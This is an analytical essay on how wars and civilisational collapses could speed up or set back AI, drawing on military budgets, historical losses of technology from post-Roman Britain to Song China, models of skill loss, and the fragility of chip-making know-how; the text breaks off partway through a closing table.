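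In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's terms, AI chips are generic equipment, because any company with enough money can order them. Their study suggests that AI companies would soon recover from the loss of a data centre as long as suppliers kept delivering. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, chips would become as hard to replace as the genetic strains in Santa Cruz. AI researchers' own code, data sets and trained models are much safer than laboratory animals, because companies can keep copies in several countries.

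A split between the United States and China would probably do less harm than the split of 1914. Researchers could still download foreign papers and trained models, even if a war made this harder, and the leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. Researchers who rely on openly published work from the other country would lose the most. They might fall behind as the American biochemists did, but the 30% loss is a poor guide to how far, because the biochemists had no online access to German work.

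AI clearly meets one of the conditions that helped the United States in the 1940s, which is that the technology already works. A government could therefore expect useful results within months. Another condition, an intact industry, is much less certain, because a war over Taiwan would threaten the chip supply from the start. AI also has plentiful funding even in peacetime, so a government would have less to add.

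### Have recent wars raised military spending on AI?

The wars since 2022 have given armed forces a strong reason to buy AI, especially for drones. In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals, so a drone that can recognise its target and steer itself over the last stretch is more likely to hit. World military spending rose 9.4% in 2024 to about $2.7 trillion, the fastest rise since the end of the Cold War.

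The US Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second covers a broader category, mostly uncrewed aircraft and other vehicles, with about $1.2 billion for software. Competition with China explains some of the spending. In mid-2025 the department also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

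These sums are small compared with what companies already spend. The full value of one of those contracts would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for less than two days in the summer of 2026. Even if the American budget for autonomous systems grew fivefold, it would be less than a third of the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

Much of the military money also goes to uses that add little to general AI. A small drone needs a compact vision system that runs on a cheap chip, and improving that system does not obviously help build an AI that is better at research. Field's point about wartime learning may apply here, since skills specific to one weapon can lose their value when the war ends. So far, recent wars have probably had much more effect on what armies buy than on when advanced AI will arrive.

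### How much could a full war effort speed AI up?

Besides placing contracts, a government fighting for survival could order chipmakers to supply AI projects before phone makers, much as American officials got scarce equipment for penicillin makers during the Second World War. It could also pool rival companies' compute in one project, and might drop safety rules that would otherwise slow the work.

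Suppose that such measures multiply the compute available to the leading project by m. With g and a again standing for the yearly growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, advanced AI comes forward by:

time gained = ln m/(g + a)

The table uses fivefold yearly growth in compute and two of the earlier estimates for algorithms.

| Compute for the leading project | Time gained if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Time gained if they improve 10-fold a year |
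|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3 months | 2 months |
| Grows fourfold | 6 months | 4 months |
| Grows tenfold | 10 months | 7 months |

The gains are modest because AI already advances so quickly that ordinary growth soon overtakes a large one-off increase in compute. A tenfold increase is possible if, for example, the leading project uses a tenth of the country's AI compute and the government gives it the rest, but the government can do this only once. Ordering more chips would take longer to help. AI used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, so taking all of it would have raised the supply of AI chips about eightfold at most, and memory makers could not have kept up.

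The formula leaves out any improvement in research. More compute would allow more experiments, and a shared project could stop rival companies from repeating each other's work. But rival companies also try different ideas, and secrecy could keep researchers from learning about each other's results. OSRD restricted the sharing of information between its divisions for security reasons. If a war effort doubled the rate of algorithmic progress for two years, it would bring advanced AI forward by a further 10 to 14 months. Nobody has shown that a government could do this in a field where companies already compete hard for the best people.

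A war effort could therefore plausibly speed AI up by a few months to two years if the chip supply survived. If the supply stopped for four years, pooling compute would shorten the resulting delay by less than one year.

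## What happened to technology in past collapses?

Past collapses put some technologies out of use for three or four centuries, far longer than any modern war has interrupted research. But usually only one region lost a technology, and people elsewhere kept the skill and could teach it again. A collapse today could set advanced AI back for at least as long, because the industrial economy is now worldwide and nobody outside it can make advanced chips.

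### How far did Britain fall after Roman rule?

Roman rule in Britain ended around AD 410, after the empire withdrew soldiers and officials to fight wars elsewhere. Potters across the island soon stopped using the wheel, and according to Ward-Perkins's *A Return to Prehistory?*, nobody took it up again for almost 300 years. Builders stopped working in mortared stone and brick. According to the historian Robin Fleming, many other skills also largely disappeared, including smelting, plank-making, quarrying, tanning and commercial butchery (Boston College, *School Notes*, 2021).

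Ordinary people felt these losses every day. Without nails they had no hobnailed boots and buried their dead without coffins, according to the London Review of Books' *Britain after Rome*. At Cadbury in Somerset, people cooked in cremation urns they took from 200-year-old cemeteries.

Ward-Perkins supposes that people in post-Roman Britain gave up the potter's wheel because too few customers remained to support specialised potters, though he admits that this is hard to believe. Esmonde Cleary (2022), in a review of Fleming's book *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE*, gives a fuller explanation. By the late fourth century, a few large potteries supplied much of the country. They depended on the empire for safe roads, and some of their pots travelled along the state's supply lines. When the empire withdrew, the large potteries failed and their techniques were lost. People kept using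 old pots and scavenged more. When they eventually began making pots again, they made only a few crude ones.

Metalworkers kept more of their craft. Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* reports a lecture in which Fleming explained that most villages could no longer smelt iron from ore but still had smithies, where smiths reforged Roman scrap. Roman ruins also supplied nearly all the stone for English churches until the 11th century.

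Ward-Perkins measures the depth of the fall by comparing post-Roman Britain with Britain before the Roman conquest. Before AD 43, people in the south imported wine and pottery from Gaul and had their own pottery industries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements. None of this existed reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries. It returned only around 700, with new silver coins, a wheel-turned pottery industry at Ipswich, and trading towns at London and Southampton. Southern Britain took about three centuries to get back to where it had been before the Romans came.

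Luxury crafts did much better. In the early seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo in eastern England buried a ruler with superb gold jewellery made by local craftsmen. The same grave held a plain wheel-made bottle, almost certainly imported, of a kind that a peasant could have owned two or three centuries earlier.

### Did metalworking collapse too?

Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, found that metal production did not collapse when Roman rule in Britain ended, at least in one part of Yorkshire. They took almost six metres of sediment from an old river channel beside the Roman town of Aldborough, where metalworkers had worked for centuries. Pollution from the furnaces had settled in the mud as it built up.

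Loveluck and colleagues measured 56 elements in thin slices of the sediment. They divided the metal levels by the level of titanium, which comes from natural dust, to remove most of the changes not caused by people. They then compared the results with written records from 1100 to 1700. For example, lead pollution fell at about the time Henry VIII closed the monasteries and salvaged lead flooded the market, and iron pollution fell at about the time of the Black Death. Because the two records matched well, they were more confident in the sediment record for earlier centuries, which have few written records.

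Iron pollution dipped only slightly after the Romans left Britain, then rose until the middle of the sixth century. It fell sharply between about 550 and 600 but recovered soon afterwards, and by around 900 it was more than twice as high as in the later Middle Ages. Lead production continued on a small scale. The University of Cambridge says bubonic plague was killing people in eastern England from the 540s, so disease may explain the sharp fall better than the end of Roman rule does.

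Loveluck and colleagues conclude that "islands" of metalworking communities survived, and they reject Fleming's account of a total economic collapse. The archaeologist Jane Kershaw told Chemistry World that the results suggest people could do this specialised work without Roman infrastructure.

The core is good evidence that metalworking continued at Aldborough, but its dates are imprecise, and before about 1100 only trends lasting several decades are reliable. It is also hard to tell how much of the fifth-century iron was newly smelted. Iron and arsenic levels rise and fall together at smelting sites, and at Aldborough they do so only from the early sixth century. Smiths reworking Roman scrap could therefore account for some of the earlier pollution.

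Pottery is good evidence about ordinary people's lives. It survives well in the ground, and a potter's wheel leaves recognisable marks on it. If wheel-made pots are missing from site after site, few people can have owned them. But we can learn little from pottery about metal goods, which people melt down, or about wood and leather, which rot. Coins show whether people used money, and new ones stopped arriving in Britain after about 402. Buildings are harder to interpret because, as Ward-Perkins concedes, people may have given up Roman styles for political or cultural reasons.

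Fleming and Loveluck may both be largely right about the places they know best. Much of the earlier evidence for a collapse comes from the south-east, while Aldborough is in the north, close to ore. Ironworkers with their own ore and fuel could keep supplying local customers after the mass market for cheap goods disappeared. The University of Cambridge says the study undermines the belief that British industry fell to pre-Roman levels. That conclusion seems fair for metal production in Yorkshire, but not for pottery and coins in the south.

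### What happened in the rest of the Roman world?

The western Mediterranean kept more of its technology than Britain did. Potters in northern Italy still used the wheel, but by the seventh century they mostly made simple cooking pots, whereas their predecessors had made jugs, plates, casseroles and much else. North African potters exported tableware until after 650, though to fewer and fewer places, and in the end mostly to the rich. When Ward-Perkins excavated the Italian port of Luna, African pottery from the third and fourth centuries was everywhere, but a piece from the sixth was rare enough to be exciting.

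Ward-Perkins suggests that the Mediterranean economy may have fallen as far as Britain's, but from a much higher starting point. Parts of southern and central Italy ended up with less trade and skilled industry than in Greek and Etruscan times, before Rome dominated the region.

Britain's nearest neighbours had no comparable collapse, and Esmonde Cleary criticises Fleming for not explaining this difference. Northern Gaul lost its Roman government too, so the loss of a state was evidently not enough on its own to destroy so many skills.

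The eastern half of the Roman Empire survived, with its capital at Constantinople. In 537 its builders finished Hagia Sophia, a church with a dome about 31 metres across, at a time when nobody in Britain was building in mortared stone. Eastern scribes kept copying Greek works of mathematics and medicine. The eastern economy shrank badly in the seventh century, after wars with Persia and the Arabs, but the empire lasted until 1453.

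Recovery was much easier when neighbours still had the lost skills, because nobody had to reinvent them. In the 670s the English abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Monkwearmouth, in north-east England. According to the monk Bede, he fetched masons from Gaul to build it and glassmakers to make the windows, and the glassmakers taught their craft to the English.

### The end of the Bronze Age

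Around 1200 BC, several states in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades. Drought, earthquakes and invasions probably all contributed. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, compares eight societies and finds very different outcomes. The Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece and the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey ended. The Assyrians and Babylonians survived, while the Cypriots and Phoenicians adapted. The trading network between these regions took about four centuries to revive.

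The Mycenaeans lost Linear B, the script that palace scribes had used to keep accounts of goods and workers, including the bronze that officials handed out to smiths. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts, and the crafts that the palaces had supported declined too. Greeks stopped putting up monumental stone buildings and may have stopped painting walls, according to History of Information's *Linear B and its Decipherment*. They continued to farm, make pottery on the wheel and speak Greek.

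Historians usually conclude that Greeks could not write for about four centuries. *The Recovery of Literacy* states that the Greeks forgot Linear B and that the earliest inscriptions in their new alphabet date from 750 BC or later. But Waal (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, argues that the gap was much shorter, and that little writing survives from it because most was on materials that have since rotted.

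Nearly all of the roughly 6,000 surviving Linear B records are on clay tablets. Many are shaped like palm leaves, which suggests to Waal that scribes normally wrote on real leaves. Her case for an earlier Greek alphabet is more detailed. The Greeks took their letters from the Phoenicians, who had settled on writing from right to left by the 11th century BC. Early Greek inscriptions run in either direction, as older Phoenician-type writing did, so the Greeks probably borrowed the alphabet before the Phoenicians fixed its direction. By the eighth century there were also 33 local versions of the Greek alphabet, and so many are unlikely to have developed in a few decades.

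If Waal is right, Greeks had an alphabet within about two centuries of the collapse, and perhaps sooner. The main objection is that nobody has found a Greek inscription from those years, even on pottery, which does not rot. Waal replies that people rarely wrote cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of the Near East, on pots in the 3,000 years they used it. Her argument is reasonable but unproven. Either way, Linear B never came back, and Greeks replaced it with an easier script learned from abroad.

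Metalworking improved in the same period. Bronze is made from copper and tin, and tin came from a few distant places, so smiths depended on long trade routes. Iron ore is much more common. The collapse in which Greece lost its palaces and script may have made iron more attractive by disrupting the tin trade, though archaeologists disagree about how much a tin shortage contributed. Macmillan's *The Greek Dark Age* dates the first use of iron tools and weapons in Greece to between 900 and 800 BC. Phoenician traders spread the alphabet and ironworking techniques from Cyprus across the Mediterranean, according to Publishers Weekly's *After 1177 B.C.*

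### Did China forget how to make coke and clocks?

In 1127 the Jurchen, a north-eastern people who had founded the Jin state, conquered northern China and drove the Song dynasty south. Historians often use this conquest as an example of lost technology, though it was not a general collapse. The Song had the most advanced industry in the world. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* puts iron production in 1078 at about 125,000 tons, six times the output in 800, and reports that coal had largely replaced charcoal by the end of the 11th century. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopaedia, repeats a common claim that iron production fell dramatically after the conquest.

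The evidence for this fall is weak. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, traces the figure of 125,000 tons to the historian Robert Hartwell. Official records list only about 3,300 tonnes of iron delivered to the state. Hartwell assumed this was a 10% tax on one part of the industry and scaled it up. Wagner finds the total believable but the method badly flawed. Without a reliable figure for 1078, nobody can say how much production fell.

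Ironworking continued under the Jin. Archaeologists have found a 12th-century iron-producing district in the far north-east, with a large mine, housing for about 1,000 workers and more than 50 smelting sites. Chinese ironworkers were still using traditional methods in the early 20th century to turn coal into coke, a cleaner fuel for furnaces. Wagner therefore sees no reason to believe that the Chinese forgot how to make it, as some historians have suggested because a famous 17th-century handbook does not mention the process. His *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* describes China's iron industry around 1600 as the largest and most efficient in the world.

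Clocks are a better example of loss. In 1092 the official Su Song and the engineer Han Gonglian built a huge astronomical clock at Kaifeng, the Song capital. Falling water turned its main wheel, and a locking mechanism made the wheel advance one step at a time. After the conquest, the conquerors moved the clock to Beijing and reassembled it, and it ran there for some years, according to Rollins College's *An instrument to interpret the "Will of Heaven"*.

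According to Zhang's *Transfer of European Clock-Making Technology into China* (2020), no one in China built another water-driven clock of this kind after the 12th century. Mechanical clocks arrived about 450 years later, when European missionaries brought them as gifts. In 1583 the Jesuit Michele Ruggieri invited a clockmaker from Macao to Zhaoqing, and they finished a clock with two local craftsmen the next year. Within a few decades the Chinese scholar Wang Zheng had built his own clock by copying European ones.

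China never lost the ability to measure time accurately. Astronomers used simpler water clocks with several tanks, which were precise enough for their work until the 19th century. Su Song's machine was an expensive device for the imperial court, so its disappearance had little effect on anyone else.

### What do these cases have in common?

| Case | Area | What people lost | What survived there | Time to recover |
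|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Roman Britain | Most of the former Roman province | Wheel-made pottery, mortared building, coinage | Jewellery, smithing and some metal production | About 300 years |
| Western Mediterranean after Rome | Much of the western empire | Most cheap, well-made goods | Some towns, trade, coins and wheel-made pottery | Several centuries |
| Mycenaean Greece | Mainland Greece and the Aegean islands | Linear B, palaces and monumental building | Farming, pottery and some trade | About 400 years for writing, or under 200 if Waal is right |
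| Northern China after 1127 | The conquered north, then the whole country for clocks | Water-driven astronomical clocks | Iron smelting, coke and simpler water clocks | About 450 years for an equivalent |

Goods were most at risk in a collapse when their makers depended on distant suppliers or a large market. Difficult work did not always disappear first. A goldsmith in seventh-century England had rarer skills than a Roman potter, but needed only one rich patron and a small amount of gold. The large Roman potteries needed thousands of customers and safe roads. Smiths at Aldborough did not depend on distant suppliers because they had ore and fuel nearby.

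The materials and machines for making advanced chips come from many countries, and a leading-edge fab has to sell enormous numbers of chips to pay for itself. A small surviving state could not support such a fab, even though a small kingdom could support a goldsmith.

Most of the recovery time was spent waiting for towns, trade and wealthy customers to return, or for someone with the skill to arrive from abroad, rather than relearning the skill. Clockmaking took 450 years to recover, but the craftsmen in Zhaoqing learned to make a clock in about a year once they had a teacher and someone who wanted one. The potter's wheel took 300 years to return to England, though potters did not need that long to learn to use it.

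These cases may also exaggerate how much people usually lose. Historians chose them because the losses were dramatic, and much of the evidence is an absence of pots, inscriptions or records. Closer study has weakened the claims about British metalworking and Chinese coke, and it may do the same for Greek writing. The loss of wheel-made pottery in Britain is much better established, because many excavations have found the same gap.

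### Would a modern collapse be different?

Several regions escaped each of these collapses. Suppose that there are n regions and that a disaster ruins each one with probability q. If they can survive without each other, the chance that all of them fail is:

qⁿ

If every region depends on all the others, the failure of any one is enough to stop them all, and the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If eight regions each have a 25% chance (q) of failing on their own, the chance that all fail is about 0.0015% when they are independent and about 90% when any one failure brings down the rest. Ancient societies were somewhere between these extremes, since they traded with each other but mostly grew their own food.

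A modern technology's place in this range depends on how many places could sustain it alone. Many countries could continue to make pottery, bricks and simple iron tools without imports. Advanced chips are near the opposite extreme, because only ASML makes the EUV machines they require. After a nuclear war, Australia or Brazil might preserve medicine and mathematics, as Constantinople did, but they could not sustain advanced chip-making.

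Food shortages could also make a modern collapse worse than past ones. Most people in the ancient world were farmers and could feed themselves after losing their towns and trade. In rich countries today only a few per cent of workers farm, and they rely on fuel, machinery and fertiliser from elsewhere. If these supplies stopped, many more people could die, including the engineers who would otherwise rebuild.

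Survivors would have plenty of steel, copper and brick to scavenge, much as the Britons scavenged Roman brick. But few of today's AI chips would still work after 30 years, whereas Roman brick was still useful after 900.

Written knowledge is the strongest reason to expect a faster recovery. Perhaps only a small group of scribes knew Linear B. Today almost nine in ten adults can read, and thousands of libraries hold books on physics, chemistry and engineering. Survivors would know from the start that electricity, antibiotics and computers are possible. They might lose much of what exists only in digital form, since reading it requires power and working computers.

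However, a technology can stay lost even when a book describing it survives. Su Song left an illustrated treatise on his clock, and the scholar Wang Zhenduo used it to reconstruct the machine in the 1950s, but in the centuries between, the treatise had not led to a revival of such clocks in China. Chip-making would be much harder to restart from books, because engineers learn much of it only by working with experienced colleagues.

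Cline strongly suspects that today's society will also collapse, and sooner rather than later, but he does not estimate the odds. He points to the supply problems of 2021 as a sign that a connected economy can be fragile, and recommends backup systems for trade, food and banking. The new fabs in Arizona could become a backup for chipmaking if the United States could also package the chips and maintain the machines. If even one region kept a working chip industry, its engineers could teach others, as the masons from Gaul did, and recovery might take decades. If none did, survivors would have far more books than the Britons or Greeks had, but no experienced chipmakers to teach them after the current generation died.

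## How do societies lose technical knowledge, and could chip-making be lost?

Societies usually lose a skill when too few people practise it to pass it on well, or when it stops paying and people give it up. Leading-edge chip-making would probably survive the loss of any one country's chip factories. But if every leading factory stood idle for ten to twenty years, much of the know-how would probably disappear. Training large AI models would be easier to relearn, because engineers keep much of that know-how in code.

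### Why might a small population lose skills?

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a skill such as net-making passes from one generation to the next:

1. Every learner in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
2. Most learners fall short. The most common result is α below the teacher's skill, and β measures how widely the results vary. A few learners do better than their teacher, through luck or experiment.
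3. A larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptionally good. If N people practise the skill, the best of them is typically β ln N above the group's average.

From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The constant ε is about 0.577 and comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for skill. Copying errors pull the average down, while having a better teacher to copy pulls it up. Skill declines when N is below:

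N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α is nine times β for a difficult skill, the threshold is about 4,500 people. A group of 5,000 would slowly get better at the skill, but if only 1,000 were left, average skill would fall by about 1.5β per generation. An easier skill, for which α is seven times β, needs only about 600 people, so the same 1,000 would keep improving at it. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first. The decline stops once people have switched to tools that are easy enough for them to copy.

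Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" in the model includes knowledge, so the model could apply to engineers as well as net-makers. The model assumes that learners can always find the best teacher. Real learners sometimes have worse teachers, which would make skills decline faster, so this assumption should lead the model to underestimate losses. If people sometimes learn from the best person and otherwise from their parents, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

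### Did it happen in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that only 800 to 1,000 of them could have been learning any one skill, because men and women did different work and children and older people rarely learned new techniques.

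By then the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Some of this difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none from the past 3,500 years. Fish bones also disappear from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits the model if such tools were easier to copy.

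Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up because they had little use for them in a cold, wet climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar climate and had far more elaborate tools. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

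Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account of Tasmania. In their view, bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make. People broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making harder things, including woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters. Losing an easy skill while keeping harder ones is nearly the opposite of what the model predicts.

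Henrich suspects that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the loss of a simple tool might reflect the loss of a harder craft. But it is uncertain whether they even fished, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model. In their reply to Vaesen, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian record for a separate paper and argued that the theory does not depend on it.

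### Do larger groups really keep more skills?

The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies should have counted everyone who shares knowledge, because a small group that regularly meets its neighbours can learn from all of them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows exactly how many people shared knowledge in the past.

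The result also depends on what "complex" means. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defines a complex technology as one whose parts depend heavily on each other. It simulated groups of 10 and 500 people who passed on a string of ones and zeros for 100 generations. The larger group improved more when the parts of the string had little effect on each other. When the parts depended heavily on each other, it still produced the best individual results but no longer reliably improved more over time. A single copying error could spoil the whole string, and learners found it harder to tell who was worth copying.

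Henrich and colleagues point out that the larger groups kept their advantage when everyone copied the best person. They also think many of the simulated error rates were too high for any teacher to have helped. Both replies seem fair, but chip-making resembles the interdependent case. A large workforce would not preserve it unless people copied the details very accurately.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, tested the idea with 543 students and paper planes. Most of the students made one plane each, after looking at planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. After eight generations, planes flew 1.21 metres further when each student had seen one earlier plane, but did not clearly improve when students had seen two or four. Fay and colleagues suggest that looking at several planes overloaded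 the students' memory, so they copied less accurately.

Four people is far below the thresholds in Henrich's model, and the students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. In earlier experiments, people could choose whom to copy, and larger groups usually did better. In one, each group learned to make both a simple tool and a better but more complex one, and the small groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the complex one. Fabs are more like these earlier experiments, because engineers measure which methods produce working chips and can ignore the rest.

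Even Vaesen, now one of the model's main critics, found some support for it in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). The model still predicts a loss of skills if ability follows an ordinary bell curve, but only after a larger fall in population. It seems safe to conclude that difficult skills need a minimum number of practitioners, but not to trust any particular estimate of that number.

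### What happens when a skill stops paying?

In Henrich's model, people keep practising a skill but get worse at it. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) describes how people can forget a skill they were still good at. Every technique in their model has a fixed cost, such as building a kiln, so it needs enough customers to be worthwhile. Each generation teaches its children only the techniques it uses.

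Suppose a society knows 100 techniques and has enough customers to pay for all of them. A plague then leaves enough customers for only 70. People drop the other 30, and the next generation never learns them. When the population begins to recover, it could pay for more techniques again, but it has to rediscover them slowly. This would help to explain why Britain took so long to recover its Roman crafts.

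Aiyar and colleagues apply the model only to the time before printing and widespread literacy. Today people can store designs in books and computers, so a technique can survive even if nobody uses it for a generation.

If a much poorer world had too few buyers to keep a leading-edge chip factory open, the factory's owners would close it even if every engineer had survived. Records of the process would remain, but it is unclear how much a later generation could do with them alone.

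### Can a modern country forget how to make something?

Matthijs Maas's *Technically Lost* surveys dozens of supposedly lost technologies. Maas distinguishes several things that people can lose, including every example of an object, its design, and the ability to manufacture it. The ability to manufacture an object can disappear even when its design survives, as two American cases from the past 40 years show.

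FOGBANK is the code name of a secret material in nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and then closed the facility that produced it. When the government later began to refurbish its W76 warheads, it needed to make FOGBANK again. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, many of the experienced staff had retired, and the government's auditors found that few records of the process existed.

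Engineers thought they had a workable process in March 2007, but the material failed its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. They needed more than another year to solve the problem. The GAO, the government's audit office, reported that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that the production problems cost $69 million.

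Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a Los Alamos laboratory account that traced the problem to modern purification of one ingredient, which removed an impurity the original process had depended on. The people who first made FOGBANK had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records might have left it out.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management contributed to the delay at least as much as the loss of trained staff. The engineers eventually succeeded, and the new material is reportedly at least as good as the old. But they had the support of a rich government and needed to make only one material.

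Records alone were not enough to reproduce the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. NASA still has all the design documents from the 1960s, but engineers who returned to the engine in 2013 had to redesign almost all of it. Workers had built each engine by hand and made small changes that nobody wrote down. The original engineers had developed parts by trial and error, without fully understanding why some of them worked. Many of the standard components in the plans were also no longer on sale.

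From cases like these, Maas draws four conditions that make a complex technology easy to lose:

- **Secrecy:** few people are allowed to know how it works.
- **Design by trial and error:** even its makers cannot fully explain why it works.
- **Tacit knowledge or custom parts:** production depends on unwritten skill, or on components that nobody else makes.
- **A closed production line:** people stop making it for some time.

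Maas is struck by how quickly know-how can fade after a production line closes, sometimes in little more than a decade.

Good records can help preserve technical knowledge. A plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons until 1989, and its workers documented every process in detail. After the plant closed, staff put the records in a vault and nearly forgot about them. Scientists at Los Alamos now use them in their work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). But Los Alamos never stopped employing nuclear weapons experts, who could understand them.

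### Are technologies ever lost for good?

Some writers think people rarely lose a technology completely. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, claimed in 2011 that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide, and readers who tried to prove him wrong mostly failed. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who compiles a history of inventions, has also found few important losses. Maas lists only the Electronium, an early machine for composing music, as a technology that nobody has since recovered or equalled.

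This is good evidence that a collapse would not erase chip-making forever. It is weaker evidence against a temporary loss, because Maas also lists many technologies that people lost for decades or centuries before recovering them. The British navy, for example, began using lemon juice to prevent scurvy in the 1790s. In 1860 it switched to a substitute that did not work, and people did not rediscover the cure until the early 20th century.

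Kelly also counts a technology as alive if anyone, anywhere, still makes it. That standard suits crafts that one enthusiast can keep going, such as hand spinning, and it might even suit simple chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. But no hobbyist could make a leading AI chip, which has more than 100 billion transistors.

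### How much of chip-making is unwritten?

Fabs record far more than the makers of FOGBANK or the F-1 did. Their machines run from stored instructions, and sensors log temperatures, pressures and defects at every stage. But making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, and small mistakes add up. If each step succeeds with probability s and there are n steps, the share of chips that work is:

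sⁿ

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of chips work. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% work, and at 99% only about one chip in 23,000 does. Real defects are not independent, and engineers can repeat some steps, but the calculation shows why a team nearly as good as TSMC's might produce almost no chips it could sell.

Engineers also cannot always tell which details matter, so Intel developed a method called "Copy Exactly!", in which a new fab reproduced the original as closely as possible, including details that nobody had shown to be important. As with FOGBANK, the process depended partly on features of the factory that no one could have written down.

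TSMC's plant in Arizona is the best evidence of how much chip-making depends on experienced people. Although TSMC had all the documents for its own process and could buy the same machines, it sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training and brought experienced workers from Taiwan to help set up the plant. Once production began, the share of working chips was reportedly about as high as in Taiwan. Experienced teachers can evidently pass on the unwritten knowledge within a few years, but nobody has shown that a new team could work it out from documents alone.

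TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and ASML more than 40,000. Far fewer understand any one step well, perhaps a few hundred worldwide for the most specialised. In Henrich's model, the hardest skill that N people can maintain has a ratio α/β of:

ε + ln N

This is about 6.8 for 500 people. It would fall only to 6.1 if half of them died, but to 4.5 if just 50 were left. The numbers are only illustrative, since engineers have written instructions and measuring equipment that net-makers did not. Still, they suggest that a skill could survive the loss of many experts, as long as the others kept working and could train new people.

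Several companies also hold much of the knowledge separately. Samsung and Intel, for example, make advanced logic chips without TSMC's help. A war that killed most of Taiwan's engineers would be a terrible loss, but the knowledge of how to make chips would survive. Knowledge held by a single company is easier to lose. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and turning the idea into a product took about three decades.

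### What would years of idle fabs destroy?

One of Maas's categories covers technologies in use today whose supply chains could easily break or whose unwritten know-how could easily be lost. Advanced chips belong in it. After a long stoppage, they would become what Maas calls "withered" technologies, which people understand in theory but could make again only after rebuilding the skills and the industry.

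To see how quickly this might happen, take the imaginary fab with 200 essential jobs and five people who can do each. Suppose it closes and trains nobody, and each year 10% of those who are left retire, die or move away for good. After t years, the expected number of jobs that nobody left can do is:

200 · (1 − 0.9ᵗ)⁵

| Years idle | Staff still available | Jobs that nobody left can do |
|---|---|---|
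| 2 | 81% | 0 |
| 5 | 59% | 2 |
| 10 | 35% | 23 |
| 20 | 12% | 105 |
| 30 | 4% | 161 |

The losses would be small at first and then grow quickly. After five years, the remaining engineers could probably fill two gaps with the help of records and colleagues in related jobs. After ten years, they would have to fill 23 at once, and might not know which one was causing a failure. After 20 years, most of the jobs would be in the same position as FOGBANK production.

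The 10% rate is a guess, and high pay might bring some people back. But the table counts everyone still available as fully skilled, although an engineer who has farmed for ten years would be badly out of practice. It also covers only one fab, and the companies that supply its machines, chemicals and spare parts would be losing people at the same time.

A freeze of two to five years after a war over Taiwan would destroy little know-how, especially since fabs elsewhere would still be running. The danger is a worldwide collapse that lasts for decades. If no fabs were running, nearly everyone who had ever made an advanced chip would be retired or dead after 40 years. Even in such a collapse, a government could preserve much of the skill by keeping one small production line open, if it could still get machines and materials. Fabs that made older, simpler chips would also help, because their staff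 would keep general skills such as working in a clean room and tracing defects.

### Would people forget how to train large AI models?

Training a large model also involves knowledge that is hard to write down. Engineers have to choose which data to use and in what proportions, notice when a training run is going wrong, and keep thousands of chips working together. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training of the model OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Perhaps a few thousand people have worked closely on training a leading model.

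Measured against Maas's conditions, AI training is less fragile than chip-making, though not completely safe:

| Condition | Leading-edge chips | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|
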